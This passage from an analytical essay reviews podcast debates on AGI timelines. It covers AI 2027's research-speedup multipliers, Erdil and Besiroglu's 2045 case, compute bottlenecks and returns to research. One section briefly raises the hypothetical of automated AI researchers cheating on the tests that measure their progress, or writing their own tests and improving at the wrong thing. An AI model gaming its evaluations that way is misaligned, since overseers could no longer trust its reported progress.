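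This is a good answer to the 0.01%, because odds that low require near certainty that something will block the trend, and Patel had not yet named an obstacle. It is a weaker argument for the explosion, because a steady trend would continue at its old speed, while the scenario has a century of research happening in a year. The AI Futures Project makes the same distinction in its forecast, which mostly extends existing trends up to the end of 2026. From 2027 the authors bend the trends upwards to allow for AI's own contribution to research, which they call much less predictable. Alexander's argument therefore supports the prediction of very capable coding agents, but the case for what follows depends on the multipliers.

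Alexander offered a precedent for acceleration. Farming and industry both sped up economic growth, and some economists fit all of history to a single curve that rises ever more steeply. On that view, growth fell off the curve around 1960, when population growth slowed and the supply of new ideas slowed with it, and AIs doing research would remove that limit. He called these models "kind of theoretical". They make an acceleration seem less strange, but they don't establish that it would take a year rather than several decades. Kokotajlo agreed that speed was the key question.

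The guests were less certain than the dates suggest. Alexander gave only about a 20% chance that things would go as fast as the scenario, and said he was defending it against someone who thought it impossible. Kokotajlo described it to Patel as roughly a median guess. But in a note added in November 2025, the AI Futures Project described 2027 as the single most likely year at the time of publication, with somewhat later medians. Lifland's median for the superhuman coder was 2030. By May 2025, Kokotajlo's own guess was more like 2028, as he told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025), and he has revised it since.

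### Why models that know so much had discovered nothing

Patel also asked why models had not turned their knowledge into discoveries, a question he had first put to Amodei. He gave the example of a researcher who noticed that a lack of magnesium affects the brain much as a migraine does, which led to the use of magnesium as a treatment.

Alexander answered that people miss such connections too. "Happy", "hapless" and "perhaps" share an old root meaning luck, but few people notice until they look it up. Patel countered with David Anthony, a scholar who saw that languages from India to Europe share words for wheels and carts. Wheels and carts are only about 6,000 years old, so Anthony inferred that the languages came from one group of people, and genetic evidence later supported his conclusion. Alexander thought Anthony had succeeded through years of work and good instincts about what to compare.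 Knowing everything doesn't help much, because even 100,000 facts make about five billion pairs, too many to check. He suggested an agent that worked through the combinations and noted promising ones on a scratch pad, which he believed nobody had properly tried.

Kokotajlo offered a more useful explanation, that developers had never trained models to do this. Very little of pretraining depends on noticing that two distant facts fit together. Training a model for discovery would test this explanation. But Kokotajlo said that setting up such training would be "really gnarly", and Patel replied, "Maybe that's why you should have longer timelines."

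Their answer again relied on the model. In the scenario, companies automate coding first rather than solving the problem directly, and the coding agents do so much of the routine work that researchers close the remaining gaps faster. This argument isn't quite circular, because the 5x multiplier assumes that humans still choose the experiments. But the later multipliers assume that AI has acquired research taste, and an AI that can't see which ideas are worth connecting may well lack it.

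In the written forecast, Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a 30% chance that getting from superhuman coder to superhuman researcher would need new scientific ideas, which they thought humans would take 2 to 15 years to find. At a steady 5x speedup, that becomes five months to three years. If Patel was right about the missing ability, then by their numbers the intelligence explosion could start as late as about 2030, even with superhuman coders in 2027.

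Kokotajlo also distrusts this type of argument in general. He told Luisa Rodriguez of the 80,000 Hours podcast that experts had spent a decade naming things deep learning couldn't do, such as causal reasoning, and that models did them a few years later. Chollet's puzzles fit the pattern, since o3 solved most of them six months after he had doubted that LLMs would. But o3 needed a new kind of training, and we can't infer from the pattern how long the next new kind will take to develop.

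Patel noticed that his objection could also be a reason to expect faster progress. If models lack only general intelligence, they should make enormous gains once they have it, because they already know so much. Kokotajlo agreed and said the scenario hardly took this into account, so it might be too slow.

### A million researchers and nobody to run them

Patel doubted that a shortage of researchers was holding AI back. His friends at the leading companies had told him that only 20 or 30 people worked on the core of pretraining. He said that if more people would help, Google would move its smartest staff onto the problem and OpenAI would hire every mathematics PhD from Harvard. He added that although Napoleon was said to be worth 40,000 soldiers, ten Napoleons were not worth 400,000.

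Kokotajlo accepted all of this. He named four inputs to AI research: research taste, the number of researchers, their serial speed (how fast each one thinks) and the computing power available for experiments. In the scenario, the number of AI researchers soon stops mattering. Their speed rises from about 20 to 90 times that of a human, after which more speed adds little. Progress then depends on taste and computing power. In the written model, having 30 times as many researchers likewise produces only a threefold gain.

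The reply deals with the headcount objection, but the argument still depends mostly on taste. The evidence on taste is a survey of eight current or former researchers and engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, all friends of the authors, who estimated how much faster their company would go if everyone were as good as its best people instead of its median ones. The median answer was 6.25x, and about 3.25x for taste alone. Kokotajlo and Lifland define a superintelligent researcher as two such steps above the best human, and 3.25 times 3.25 is about 10, which takes the multiplier from 25x to 250x. They argue that the gap between good and excellent researchers shows no sign of narrowing at the top, so there is probably a lot of room above it. That may be true, but the steepest part of the explosion depends on taste beyond the human range, which nobody has observed.

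Patel next asked why a million AIs, thinking at high speed and constantly copying themselves, would know how to work together within months. Early humans already had advantages over other animals, he said, yet they took some 200,000 years to come up with joint-stock companies and functioning states.

Alexander compared the AIs to ants and bees, which cooperate closely because they share genes and therefore goals. Patel said his concern was that a group can agree on everything and still not know how to run a huge organisation. The better reply was that the AIs would have read the management books, could copy human hierarchies and use Slack, and could be trained in teams on group tasks. Alexander also argued that the research multiplier would fit decades of cultural evolution into one year. That argument is circular, because the multiplier is supposed to come from an organisation that already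 works.

The scenario allows six to eight months for this. Kokotajlo asked Patel how long he would allow, and Patel suggested five years. Kokotajlo said that at 50 times human speed, that would be 250 years for the AIs, "more than enough" to sort it out. The conversion works only if organisations improve by thinking, because if they improve by running experiments, they have to wait for the same scarce chips as everyone else. Kokotajlo conceded that it might take 18 months, or only two, instead of six.

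### Learning from the outside world

Patel also suspected that AIs confined to a data centre would lose touch with reality. They need far more data than people do to learn the same thing, and fixing that might require learning on the job in the real world. They might also learn to cheat on the tests that measure their research.

Kokotajlo replied that AI research can mostly be tested against reality inside the data centre, where a new training method either produces a better model on the same chips or doesn't. The AIs would keep learning from these results and could write new tests when the old ones stopped being useful. When Patel pressed him, he conceded that the process might still go wrong. His answer is convincing for anything the company can measure, but less so for general ability, because AIs that write their own tests could keep improving at the wrong thing.

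The problem is much bigger for technologies outside computing. Patel said engineers built the steam engine before anyone had a theory of heat, and deep learning took off thanks to chips made for video games. He suggested that a million superintelligences asked to cure cancer in the 1960s might have had to develop the whole chip industry first. Alexander thought they would look for the route with the fewest obstacles. Kokotajlo agreed that they would have to learn by doing, but argued that they would learn more from each attempt than humans do.

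Alexander estimated that superintelligences could be producing a million robots a month within a year. In the Second World War, American car factories took about three years to go from the decision to convert to building a bomber an hour, and he assumed that superintelligences would be three times faster. Patel pointed out that a humanoid robot is much more complicated than a bomber, and Alexander replied that modern factories are also more sophisticated. The threefold speedup was a guess. When Kokotajlo explained the same reasoning to Rodriguez, he used a speedup of about five, supposing that Elon Musk builds up an industry about twice as fast as other leading industrialists and that a superintelligence would be at least twice as fast as Musk.

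Kokotajlo then asked Patel to assume that superintelligence arrived in early 2028 with the president's full support, and to guess when robots and automated factories could keep running if every human disappeared. Patel guessed 2040. Kokotajlo called that "Ten years, basically, instead of one year", and said they agreed on the core model. Douthat, citing supply chains and the difficulty of getting land for a factory, told Kokotajlo he would bet on five to ten years for a similar step.

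## Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu on AGI around 2045 (April 2025)

The *AI 2027* forecast depends on AI speeding up its own research many times over. In *AGI is still 30 years away*, a Dwarkesh Podcast episode released on 17 April 2025, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu told Patel that they did not expect such a speedup, mainly because they thought experiments would run short of computing power. This disagreement explains much of the 18-year gap between the two forecasts.

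In other ways they were close to Aschenbrenner. They had spent years at Epoch AI measuring how computing power drives AI progress, and they expected AI to run most of the economy eventually. Erdil's colleague Matthew Barnett told him in their *Disagreements on AGI timelines* that Erdil had the most conservative timelines of anyone at Epoch.

Erdil told Patel that AI would be able to do everything a remote worker does around 2045. Besiroglu said he would shorten that by five years or 20%, which puts his date around 2040. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), published nine days later, Erdil gave a median of 20 years and about a 30% chance that it would take ten years or less.

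### Counting the missing abilities

Patel asked why full automation should take decades when models had gone from ChatGPT to written reasoning in about two years. Erdil replied that no trend line ends in full automation. He said that extrapolating from the share of the economy AI has already automated would give an estimate of centuries, because that share is so small, and he didn't believe that estimate either.

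Besiroglu instead counted large new capabilities, which he called unlocks. Over the previous ten years AI had mastered complex games such as Go and Dota, then language, then abstract reasoning with some coding and mathematics, or about one unlock every three years. The computing power used to train the biggest models had grown by nine or ten orders of magnitude since AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, so each unlock had taken about three orders of magnitude more computing power.

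The two rates agreed in the past because computing power was growing by about one order of magnitude a year. Besiroglu thought only three or four more orders of magnitude were left before AI took up a sizeable share of world output. Epoch AI's estimates suggest that developers could use up most of that growth by 2030. Its *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* put the largest feasible training run by then at about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, a jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The first likely limit was electricity, followed by chip production. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* projected models using 1,000 times the computing power of the largest ones at the time of writing.

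The two rates therefore give very different answers about the future:

| Unlocks still needed | Date at one every three years | Extra computing power at three orders each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2028 | 1,000 times |
| 3 | 2034 | A billion times |
| 7 | 2046 | 10²¹ times |

The remaining scaling would allow about one more unlock, while 20 years at the old pace would bring about seven. Neither guest said how many AI still needed. Besiroglu suggested three, saying "maybe" for each: staying coherent over very long tasks, acting autonomously, and understanding images, sound and video as fully as a person does. If those were the only ones needed, the old pace would deliver them by 2034, eleven years before Erdil's date. Reaching 2045 at that pace would require about four more, which neither guest named.

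Longer gaps between unlocks would also give a date around 2045, and that seems closer to what they meant. Neither of them made the following calculation, but its result is close to their date. If better algorithms added half an order of magnitude a year, as Aschenbrenner estimated, the past decade brought 14 or 15 orders of magnitude in total, or nearly five per unlock. The next 20 years would bring three or four from bigger training runs and ten from algorithms, enough for nearly three unlocks. The calculation assumes that algorithms keep improving at the same speed after growth in computing power slows. Erdil doubted that because he thought most important algorithms took a lot of computing power to discover and worked only at large scale.

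The count also depends on how finely past unlocks are divided. If coding and mathematics count separately, there were five unlocks in ten years, or one every two years. But then the missing abilities must be divided just as finely, and nobody knows how to do that for abilities that don't exist yet. Three events are also too few to establish a rate. If unlocks arrive at random, three in a decade would be unsurprising whether the average was one every 12 years or one every 16 months. The count is a good reason to doubt that one more breakthrough will be enough, but it is too imprecise to support 2045 over 2035.

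### Computing power for the workers

One of two other estimates in Erdil's written case extrapolated Nvidia's revenue growth to the point where revenue matched the wages of remote workers worldwide. That would take about eight years if growth didn't slow, but he expected it to slow.

The other concerned the computing power needed to run AI workers after training them. Erdil assumed that the first AIs able to do all remote work would use at least as much as the brains of the people they replaced. He put a human brain at about 10¹⁵ operations a second, which makes roughly 10²⁵ for all the world's brains. At the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips could do about 4 × 10²¹, or 1/2,500 of that. If chip prices keep falling as they have, in 20 years $10 trillion a year would buy about 10²⁶, ten times the total for all human brains.

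This is a rough guide at best. Erdil's earlier essay, *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (2024), gave a range of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ for the brain, so the total could be ten times too high or too low. The comparison also counts everybody's brain, although only some people work remotely. And companies could use their AIs to replace the most productive people first. Erdil accepted that this would matter eventually, but pointed out that AI in 2025 was earning only about $10,000 a year per high-end chip, close to average world output per person.

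### Moravec's paradox

Erdil and Besiroglu thought that people who expected AGI soon were impressed by the wrong abilities. In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could easily match adults at checkers but not one-year-olds at seeing and moving around. **Moravec's paradox** is the general observation that tasks people find hard are often easy for machines, and vice versa. The usual explanation is that sight and movement evolved over hundreds of millions of years, while evolution has had very little time to shape our ability to do algebra.

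Erdil argued that the human brain must learn more efficiently than AI models, at least in some areas. By age 30 it has performed some 10²³ to 10²⁵ operations, no more than developers now use to train a leading model, and it has seen far less data. The genome is far too small to store the brain's connections, so evolution could only have improved the brain's design and how it learns. Erdil expected the improvement to be greatest for skills that are both very old and important for survival. Moravec's explanation considered only a skill's age, and Erdil thought it failed for communication, which is ancient but faced little selection pressure until humans had culture.

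On this view, people misjudge which skills are hard because they notice differences between people. Mathematical talent varies enormously, so mathematics looks difficult, while picking up a cup looks easy because nearly everyone can do it. Besiroglu told Patel that this also makes human tests misleading for AI. A person who wins programming contests is usually a good engineer, but OpenAI's o3-mini, perhaps the best model at contest problems in April 2025, was not the best at helping people write code.

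The paradox doesn't support a date of 2045 as clearly as they suggested. In the 2024 essay, Erdil listed the jobs he expected to resist automation longest, such as car mechanic, plumber and surgeon, and none of them is remote work. He expected software engineering and the abstract reasoning in scientific research, including AI research, to be among the first tasks automated. *AI 2027* depends on a similar order. In the interview, he answered that a researcher's job includes much more than abstract reasoning, such as handling vague instructions and huge code bases. Besiroglu added that models were poor at judging which ideas would be useful later.

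Patel argued that the paradox instead implied AI should soon be capable of long-term planning. An animal can't book a flight, he said, and long-term planning is what separates people from other animals, which suggests it evolved recently. Erdil replied that animals do pursue long-term goals and already have many of the abilities a good worker needs. He thought people pulled ahead mainly because language and culture gave them much better material to learn from, and that putting animals' abilities into today's AI might be enough for AGI.

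The forecast depends on whether planning is an evolutionarily old skill or a new one, which Patel and Erdil left unsettled. AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* argues that nobody has tested the paradox, that it mostly reflects which problems AI researchers have chosen to work on, and that it can't predict which problems will be hard. The last point seems right at least for remote work, where Patel and Erdil used the paradox to reach opposite conclusions.

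### Is a language model nearly general?

Patel raised Aschenbrenner's idea of unhobbling, describing current models as baby AGIs that lacked only training on tools like Slack and the context of a job. Besiroglu replied that one could have said five years earlier that AlphaZero, the program that taught itself Go and chess, was a small general intelligence that only needed some text and context. Erdil added that when people tried the same approach on mathematics, it didn't work very well.

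Patel's best reply was that developers had already removed two such limits with little extra computing power. Turning a pretrained model into ChatGPT took about 1% more, and reasoning also took a small fraction of the total. He asked why operating a computer should be any different. Besiroglu answered that these steps look small only because most of the work came before them. In 2015, a team that wanted a reasoning model would have needed tens of thousands of chips, trillions of words of text, and ways to run the model fast enough to train it. He expected the same of agency, where the last step might look simple in three or five years, after years of work on everything it depended on.

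Patel said that by 2025 the expensive base already existed, whereas a team in 2015 had nothing to build on. His argument is the stronger one here. AlphaZero knew only board games, while a language model has read about nearly every job, so AlphaZero's failure to spread beyond games is weak evidence about language models. But two abilities that were easy to add don't show that every remaining one will be. Besiroglu also conceded something, since agency within three to five years would mean 2028 to 2030, close to Aschenbrenner's date. So the real disagreement was about how much would still be missing after that.

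Erdil's best evidence that something was missing came from Claude Plays Pokémon, in which Anthropic's model played a 1990s video game that nobody had specifically trained it to play. Claude had read plenty about the game and could probably have given decent advice to a player stuck in Mount Moon, an early cave, but it got stuck there itself for 48 hours. Patel said it only had to connect its knowledge to its actions, and Erdil asked whether that was easy. Erdil also said that many human skills lack good training data, so reading everything would not be enough.

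Patel had also cited METR's time horizons, and Erdil returned to them later. He said METR has to use tasks that are compact and easy to score, such as repairing a model whose internal numbers someone has scrambled. A person who can do this is probably a good researcher, because research skills go together in people, but an AI may have this skill without the others.

The distinction between clean and messy work has held up well. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* expects models by the end of 2026 to manage software tasks that take people years, as long as the results are easy to check and the work needs few new ideas. It puts the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 at a little under 30%, but that is almost double the author's earlier figure, so he doesn't share Erdil's timeline. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines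 in 2026?* (2026) calls the gap between clean and messy work one of the four biggest open questions in AGI forecasting.

### What would change their minds

Patel asked Erdil and Besiroglu what would convince them that they were wrong. Besiroglu wanted to see an AI download an arbitrary game from the online shop Steam and play it to the end. The game would have to be new enough that the model had never read a guide to it. He also wanted to see AI do other long tasks, outside particular software environments.

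ARC-AGI-3, on which GPT-6 Astra did well, is a partial version of this test, but its games are tiny compared with a commercial game. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), published two months before Astra's release, described a benchmark built on a complex board game and concluded that AI struggled to learn from experience.

Besiroglu's other test was revenue. Patel mentioned that $100 billion of revenue would count as OpenAI reaching AGI under its contract. Besiroglu put the chance of that revenue at perhaps 40%, without saying by when. He said reaching it wouldn't change his mind much, but $500 billion would. Patel argued that AlphaZero could never have earned $100 billion, so a system that did must be accomplishing something for people, and Erdil replied that people pay trillions for oil.

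OpenAI is still well short of either figure. You and Bye (2026) report in *An update on AI's most important number* that its annualized revenue was over $40 billion in August 2026, up from $13 billion a year earlier. If revenue kept tripling each year, it would pass $500 billion around the end of 2028, but You and Bye say that even doubling in a year is extremely rare for a technology company with revenue above $1 billion. The game is a better test of ability than revenue, which also depends on prices and on how many firms have adopted the product.

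### Explosive growth without an intelligence explosion

Although they expected a long wait, Erdil and Besiroglu thought that AI would eventually make the economy grow by 30% a year or more, about ten times the usual rate. At 30%, the economy would double in about two years and eight months. The episode's description has it doubling every year or two, which would require annual growth of 41% to 100%.

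They objected to the term "intelligence explosion", which Besiroglu compared to calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Engines mattered, but so did simultaneous changes in farming, transport, law, finance and cities. He did not think a shortage of good reasoning was holding back the world economy.

Erdil used a standard economic model to explain this. Output depends on labour and on capital, meaning machines and buildings. He gave their elasticities, the percentage by which output rises when an input rises by 1%, as roughly 0.6 and 0.3. Doubling the workforce alone would therefore raise output by about 52%, and doubling capital alone by about 23%. Doubling both would raise it by about 87%, before counting any new technology. China grew by around 10% a year mostly by adding capital and adopting existing technology. AI could let the workforce grow as well, because firms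 could build workers as they now build machines.

Besiroglu estimated for Patel that the number of AI workers could double about once a year if chips could run software as good as the brain's. An H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, performs about as many operations a second as a brain and costs about $30,000. With such software, it could earn a wage of $50,000 to $100,000 a year and pay for itself in well under a year, and its owner could then buy more chips. The estimate leaves out electricity and buildings, and the wage would presumably fall as AI workers multiplied. Erdil estimated that chips were actually earning $10,000 a year, which would make the payback three years. But that figure comes from models that couldn't do most jobs, so it is a poor guide to what fully capable ones would earn.

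Patel asked why this growth couldn't start in one place, with robot factories in a desert building more robot factories. Erdil found that more plausible than an explosion in software alone. But he thought it would be much more efficient to spread AI through the existing economy, because a chip depends on suppliers all over the world and AI companies learn a lot from having millions of users. This is also why the expected boom doesn't bring his date forward. In *AI 2027*, AI first speeds up its own research and then transforms the economy. Erdil expected the speedup to begin only after AI had automated much of the economy, by which time most of the wait for a complete remote worker would be over.

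Patel raised economists' standard objection, Baumol's cost disease. As some industries become very productive, their products get cheap and most spending shifts to industries that still improve slowly, which holds back growth. Besiroglu agreed that this happens, but said the argument doesn't imply a growth rate until someone specifies how large the slow-improving industries are and how easily other things can replace what they produce. Erdil added that people who lost their jobs to AI would move into those industries and increase their output. A software engineer might become a physical worker, probably at a much higher wage than physical workers earn now.

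Erdil and Besiroglu had used bottlenecks to argue against a software-only explosion, but the two positions are compatible. Copying AI researchers inside a data centre adds thinking while the supply of chips stays nearly fixed, whereas broad automation increases chips, factories, data and labour together. But broad automation eventually requires AI to do physical work, which Erdil, citing Moravec's paradox, considers the hardest part to automate.

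Erdil thought regulation was the strongest objection. Governments have managed to prevent human cloning, and he couldn't rule out similar limits on AI, though he thought it was too valuable and too important to national security for them to be likely. He told Patel that a 10% to 20% chance of worldwide rules strict enough to prevent explosive growth was not unreasonable.

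## Whether a shortage of computing power would stop automated AI research from speeding itself up

Erdil and Besiroglu doubted that AI research could keep speeding itself up, mainly because they expected it to run short of chips. Patel had already interviewed Kokotajlo and Alexander, so he could put the opposite case to Erdil and Besiroglu. He also cited a poll of AI researchers that Kokotajlo had described.

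### How the loop would work

Patel said that automated AI researchers would find ways to run models with less computing power. The same chips could then run more of these researchers, who would find further improvements. Reducing the computing power needed for training would also let them run more experiments. Besiroglu guessed that a model as good as the original GPT-4 had already become about a hundred times cheaper to run. Patel added that a large automated workforce would have plenty to do in parallel, because AI research also includes writing low-level code, building training environments and looking for better ways to adjust a model's parameters.

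Besiroglu called this a decent way to think about the problem. But automated AI research speeds itself up only if new improvements don't become too hard to find and extra researchers can make up for a lack of chips. He thought the data on the first condition were ambiguous, and he doubted the second.

### Why chips might set the pace

As evidence, Besiroglu said that better algorithms have tended to arrive with more computing power. He said that traditional software had become about 30% more efficient each year, roughly as fast as hardware improved. AI software kept a similar pace until the deep-learning era, when algorithms and computing power both began to improve faster. He also said that important ideas often came from companies with many chips, and that several of them were ways of using chips better. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, lets chips process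 text in parallel. FlashAttention speeds up one of the transformer's main calculations, and the Chinchilla scaling law helps developers divide computing power between a bigger model and more training text.

Patel answered that two things can rise together without one causing the other. He pointed out that OpenAI had overtaken Google DeepMind with far less computing power, an argument Kokotajlo had also made to him. Erdil replied that if research needs both good ideas and chips, a badly run company can waste its chips and lose to a better-run one. The example shows that ideas matter, but not what a company could do with a thousand times as many researchers and no more chips.

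Patel then suggested asking the researchers. Besiroglu said researchers often overstate the role of clever thinking, for instance by crediting a result to an elegant idea from physics that they added later to impress reviewers. Erdil objected that nobody has seen what happens when a whole industry's computing power is cut to a thirtieth. Researchers might know what they would do with a thirtieth of their own, but they would still benefit from discoveries other people made with more.

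Besiroglu knew that some companies had several pretraining teams with different numbers of people and chips, but none had published a comparison. He doubted that even such a comparison would settle much, because companies rarely give a huge team almost no chips.

In both interviews, Patel asked his guests for a historical case in which output grew quickly although producers could increase only one input. Kokotajlo suggested the Industrial Revolution, when machinery and buildings grew much faster than the population. That took generations, while *AI 2027* allows about a year. Erdil said the answer depends on the inputs. An aircraft maker short of aluminium can use a worse metal and accept that its planes will burn more fuel, but an excellent general with 100 soldiers will achieve little.

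### What the poll implies

Patel told Erdil and Besiroglu that researchers in Kokotajlo's poll expected to make a third of their usual progress with a thirtieth of their computing power. The question used a thirtieth because AIs that work 30 times faster get only a thirtieth as much chip time per hour of work. Patel then misstated the ratio, saying that with a tenth of the computing power progress "only goes down one third", which makes chips look less important. Under either formula below, researchers who make a third of their usual progress with a thirtieth of the chips would make between 48% and 62% of it with a tenth, not the 67% that Patel's version implies.

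We can use the original ratio to calculate the effect of having 30 times as many researchers if we assume constant returns to scale, meaning that 30 times the researchers with 30 times the chips would make 30 times the progress. With only the original number of chips, each researcher has a thirtieth of the usual computing power and makes a third of the usual progress. Thirty times a third is ten, so total progress is ten times as fast. This holds for any formula that fits the poll and has constant returns.

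For larger numbers of researchers, the answer depends on the formula. Economists often use the **Cobb-Douglas** formula, which multiplies the inputs together after raising each to a fixed power. If researchers, chips and progress all start at 1, the version that fits the poll is:

progress = researchers^0.677 × chips^0.323

The second exponent is 0.323 because 1/30 raised to that power is about 1/3. Under this formula, every tenfold increase in researchers multiplies the rate of progress by about 4.75, however many researchers there already are. A thousand times as many researchers would make progress about 107 times as fast.

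The **CES** formula has an extra setting, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. (CES stands for "constant elasticity of substitution".) Cobb-Douglas is the special case in which the elasticity is 1. When it is 0.5, replacement is harder, and the version that fits the same poll is:

1 ÷ progress = 0.931 ÷ researchers + 0.069 ÷ chips

One way to read this is that researchers' work takes up 93.1% of the time a piece of research needs, and waiting for chips takes up the other 6.9%. With 30 times as many researchers, the work takes only 3.1% of the original time. Adding the 6.9% spent waiting brings the total to 10%, so progress is ten times as fast. With a thousand times as many researchers, the total is about 7%. Because the waiting time never shrinks, progress can't become more than 14.5 times as fast.

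| Researchers, with the same chips | Progress under Cobb-Douglas | Progress under CES, elasticity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 times as many | 10x | 10x |
| 100 times as many | 23x | 13x |
| 1,000 times as many | 107x | 14x |
| Any number | No limit | Never above 14.5x |

The gap between 107x and 14x comes entirely from the choice of formula, since both formulas fit the same answer. This is why Besiroglu wanted evidence from very unbalanced cases.

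Kokotajlo and Lifland's written account of the poll differs from Patel's. In their account, six AI safety researchers answered a question on Slack about how fast they would work with a tenth of their computing power. The median answer was 60% of their usual speed, and answers ranged from 20% to 100%. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% because they thought research at the leading companies needs more chips. They then extrapolated to 22% for a thirtieth of the computing power, which gave them their 7x speedup. Patel's ratio would have given them 10x. When fitted to the 22% figure, the Cobb-Douglas formula gives a speedup of about 46x for a thousand times as many researchers, and the CES formula never exceeds about 8x.

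The poll also gives some evidence about which formula is closer. The same six people were asked about having ten times their usual computing power, and their median answer was that they would work only 1.18x as fast. If a tenth of the chips cuts speed to 60%, Cobb-Douglas implies that ten times the chips should raise it to 1.67x, while the CES formula with an elasticity of 0.5 implies 1.07x. Fitting both medians gives an elasticity of about 0.63 and a ceiling of about 37x. The answers fit a fairly low ceiling better than no ceiling, but guesses from six people can't establish one.

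A second survey that Kokotajlo and Lifland used supports the same conclusion. It asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies to imagine 30 copies of every colleague, each working 30 times as fast. They expected overall AI progress to become between 1.5 and 20 times as fast, with an average of about 5x. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled this to 10x for algorithms alone, since computing power supplies about half of current progress. For the same 900-fold increase in labour, the formulas fitted to Patel's ratio give 100x under Cobb-Douglas and 14x under CES. The employees may also have expected copies to duplicate each other's work, so we can't attribute the whole shortfall to a shortage of chips.

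### Better experiments instead of more researchers

Kokotajlo and Lifland's model relies more on research taste than on the number of researchers, so it doesn't depend on Cobb-Douglas being right. AIs that choose experiments well learn more from each hour of chip time, which has much the same effect as having more chips. Under the CES formula above, a company limited to 14x could reach 140x if its AIs learned ten times as much from every experiment.

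Kokotajlo and Lifland use the same argument against Amdahl's law, the rule that a process can't go more than ten times faster if a tenth of it stays at the old speed. They say research is not a fixed list of tasks, so choosing experiments that were twice as valuable would double the rate of progress even if AI didn't make experiments run faster. The argument is sound, but it too depends on AI having much better taste than the best humans.

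There is now a little evidence on taste. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic compared its models with human researchers on decisions about AI research. Claude Mythos Preview beat the humans 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025. That is a real improvement, although the company was assessing its own model. The comparison also doesn't measure how much more anyone would have learned from the model's choices, which is what the multipliers depend on.

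Patel described the other way around the shortage, in which training takes less computing power, so researchers can run more experiments. This works if they can learn what they need from runs that are small or use little computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that pretraining algorithms have improved by a factor of 2.5 a year at the largest scale but only 1.5 a year at small scale. Over five years, those rates would compound to about 98 times at large scale and under 8 times at small scale.

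Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms help only when training runs are big enough to use them. Automated researchers could then discover any number of improvements, but models would stop getting better until the company had more chips. A more optimistic explanation of the same figures is that researchers may have concentrated on algorithms for large training runs because they knew bigger runs were coming. If the supply of chips stopped growing, they might look for improvements that didn't require more chips.

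### How quickly ideas get harder to find

Besiroglu said that even if experiments didn't matter, automated AI research might not speed itself up. Past discoveries help researchers make new ones, but the easiest discoveries come first. Economists combine these two effects in a single number, often called *r*, which is how many times software efficiency doubles when total research effort to date doubles.

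Suppose that doubling software efficiency also doubles the number of AI researchers a company can run, and let *r* be the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If *r* is 1, each doubling of efficiency takes as long as the previous one, and growth is exponential. If *r* is 2, each doubling takes about 29% less time than the one before, and progress accelerates. If *r* is 0.5, each takes twice as long as the one before, and progress slows. Besiroglu and his colleagues studied traditional software, computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, and could not tell whether the result would be acceleration or steady exponential growth.

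Kokotajlo and Lifland's median implies an *r* of about 4, at which each doubling takes about 41% less time than the one before. They report that Tom Davidson, who has modelled how AI could speed up AI research, had lowered his estimate of *r* from 2 to 1.2, at which each doubling takes about 11% less time. Davidson still gave a 50% chance that full automation would fit three years of normal AI progress into one. According to Kokotajlo and Lifland, Erdil and Barnett expected *r* to be near or below 1 after accounting for the need for experiments and data, and expected software efficiency to rise less than tenfold before the feedback loop weakened.

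Much of this disagreement is about how to measure progress. Researchers usually ask how much less computing power a new algorithm needs to match an old model. Kokotajlo and Lifland prefer to ask how much more an old algorithm would need to match a new model, which could be an enormous amount. They compare this to the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, who would never match the best chess programs even if he studied for billions of years. They are probably right that the usual method misses something, but nobody can run the old algorithms at the scale needed to measure how much, so their higher *r* is mostly a judgement.

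Patel asked Besiroglu how likely a software-only explosion would be if AGI arrived in 2027. "Quite high", Besiroglu said, because there would have been little time to add computing power, so most of the progress must have come from software. Patel had been treating the date of AGI and how strongly automated AI research would speed itself up as separate questions, but by Besiroglu's reasoning, evidence for an early AGI should also make a strong speedup seem more likely.

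### Has AI sped up AI research so far?

Patel told both Kokotajlo and Erdil about a highly paid AI researcher who said that models saved him four to eight hours a week on familiar work and far more on unfamiliar work. Patel put the second figure at about 24 hours when talking to Kokotajlo and 24 to 36 when talking to Erdil. Kokotajlo thought the difference was easy to explain, because people spend much of their time on an unfamiliar subject looking things up, and models have already read everything. Erdil said he didn't see such a large acceleration in the data.

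Early measurements supported Erdil. Cunningham and colleagues cite an influential study from 2025, by Joel Becker and others, which found that AI made experienced software developers less productive. Later figures are much higher, although most of them come from people's own estimates:

- Technical workers whom METR surveyed in 2026 reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive.
- Anthropic staff reported a gain of about four times from using Claude, according to the company's safety report on Mythos Preview in April 2026.
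- Anthropic also reported that its engineers were merging about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.
- OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power spent on running coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months.

None of these figures measures progress in AI research. Engineers can write eight times as much code without learning eight times as much from it, and OpenAI's share could have started near zero. OpenAI's figure suggests that the company finds its coding models valuable, since it could have used those chips for experiments. But it also illustrates the shortage, because running AI researchers uses chips that their experiments need.

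Test results are also mixed. Cunningham and colleagues report that recent models usually beat people given 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but often fail at complex debugging.

Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists and AI researchers, used figures like these to estimate whether the loop can yet sustain itself. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that would continue with no growth in human labour or computing power. It requires the product of three numbers to be greater than 1:

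1. **The return to research.** This is the same quantity as *r*. They set it at about 1, because algorithms have become roughly three times as efficient each year while research effort has also roughly tripled.
2. **The effect of better models on research.** This is the percentage by which research effort rises when a model gains one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks.
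3. **The effect of better algorithms on models.** They estimate this at about 6.5 on the same scale.

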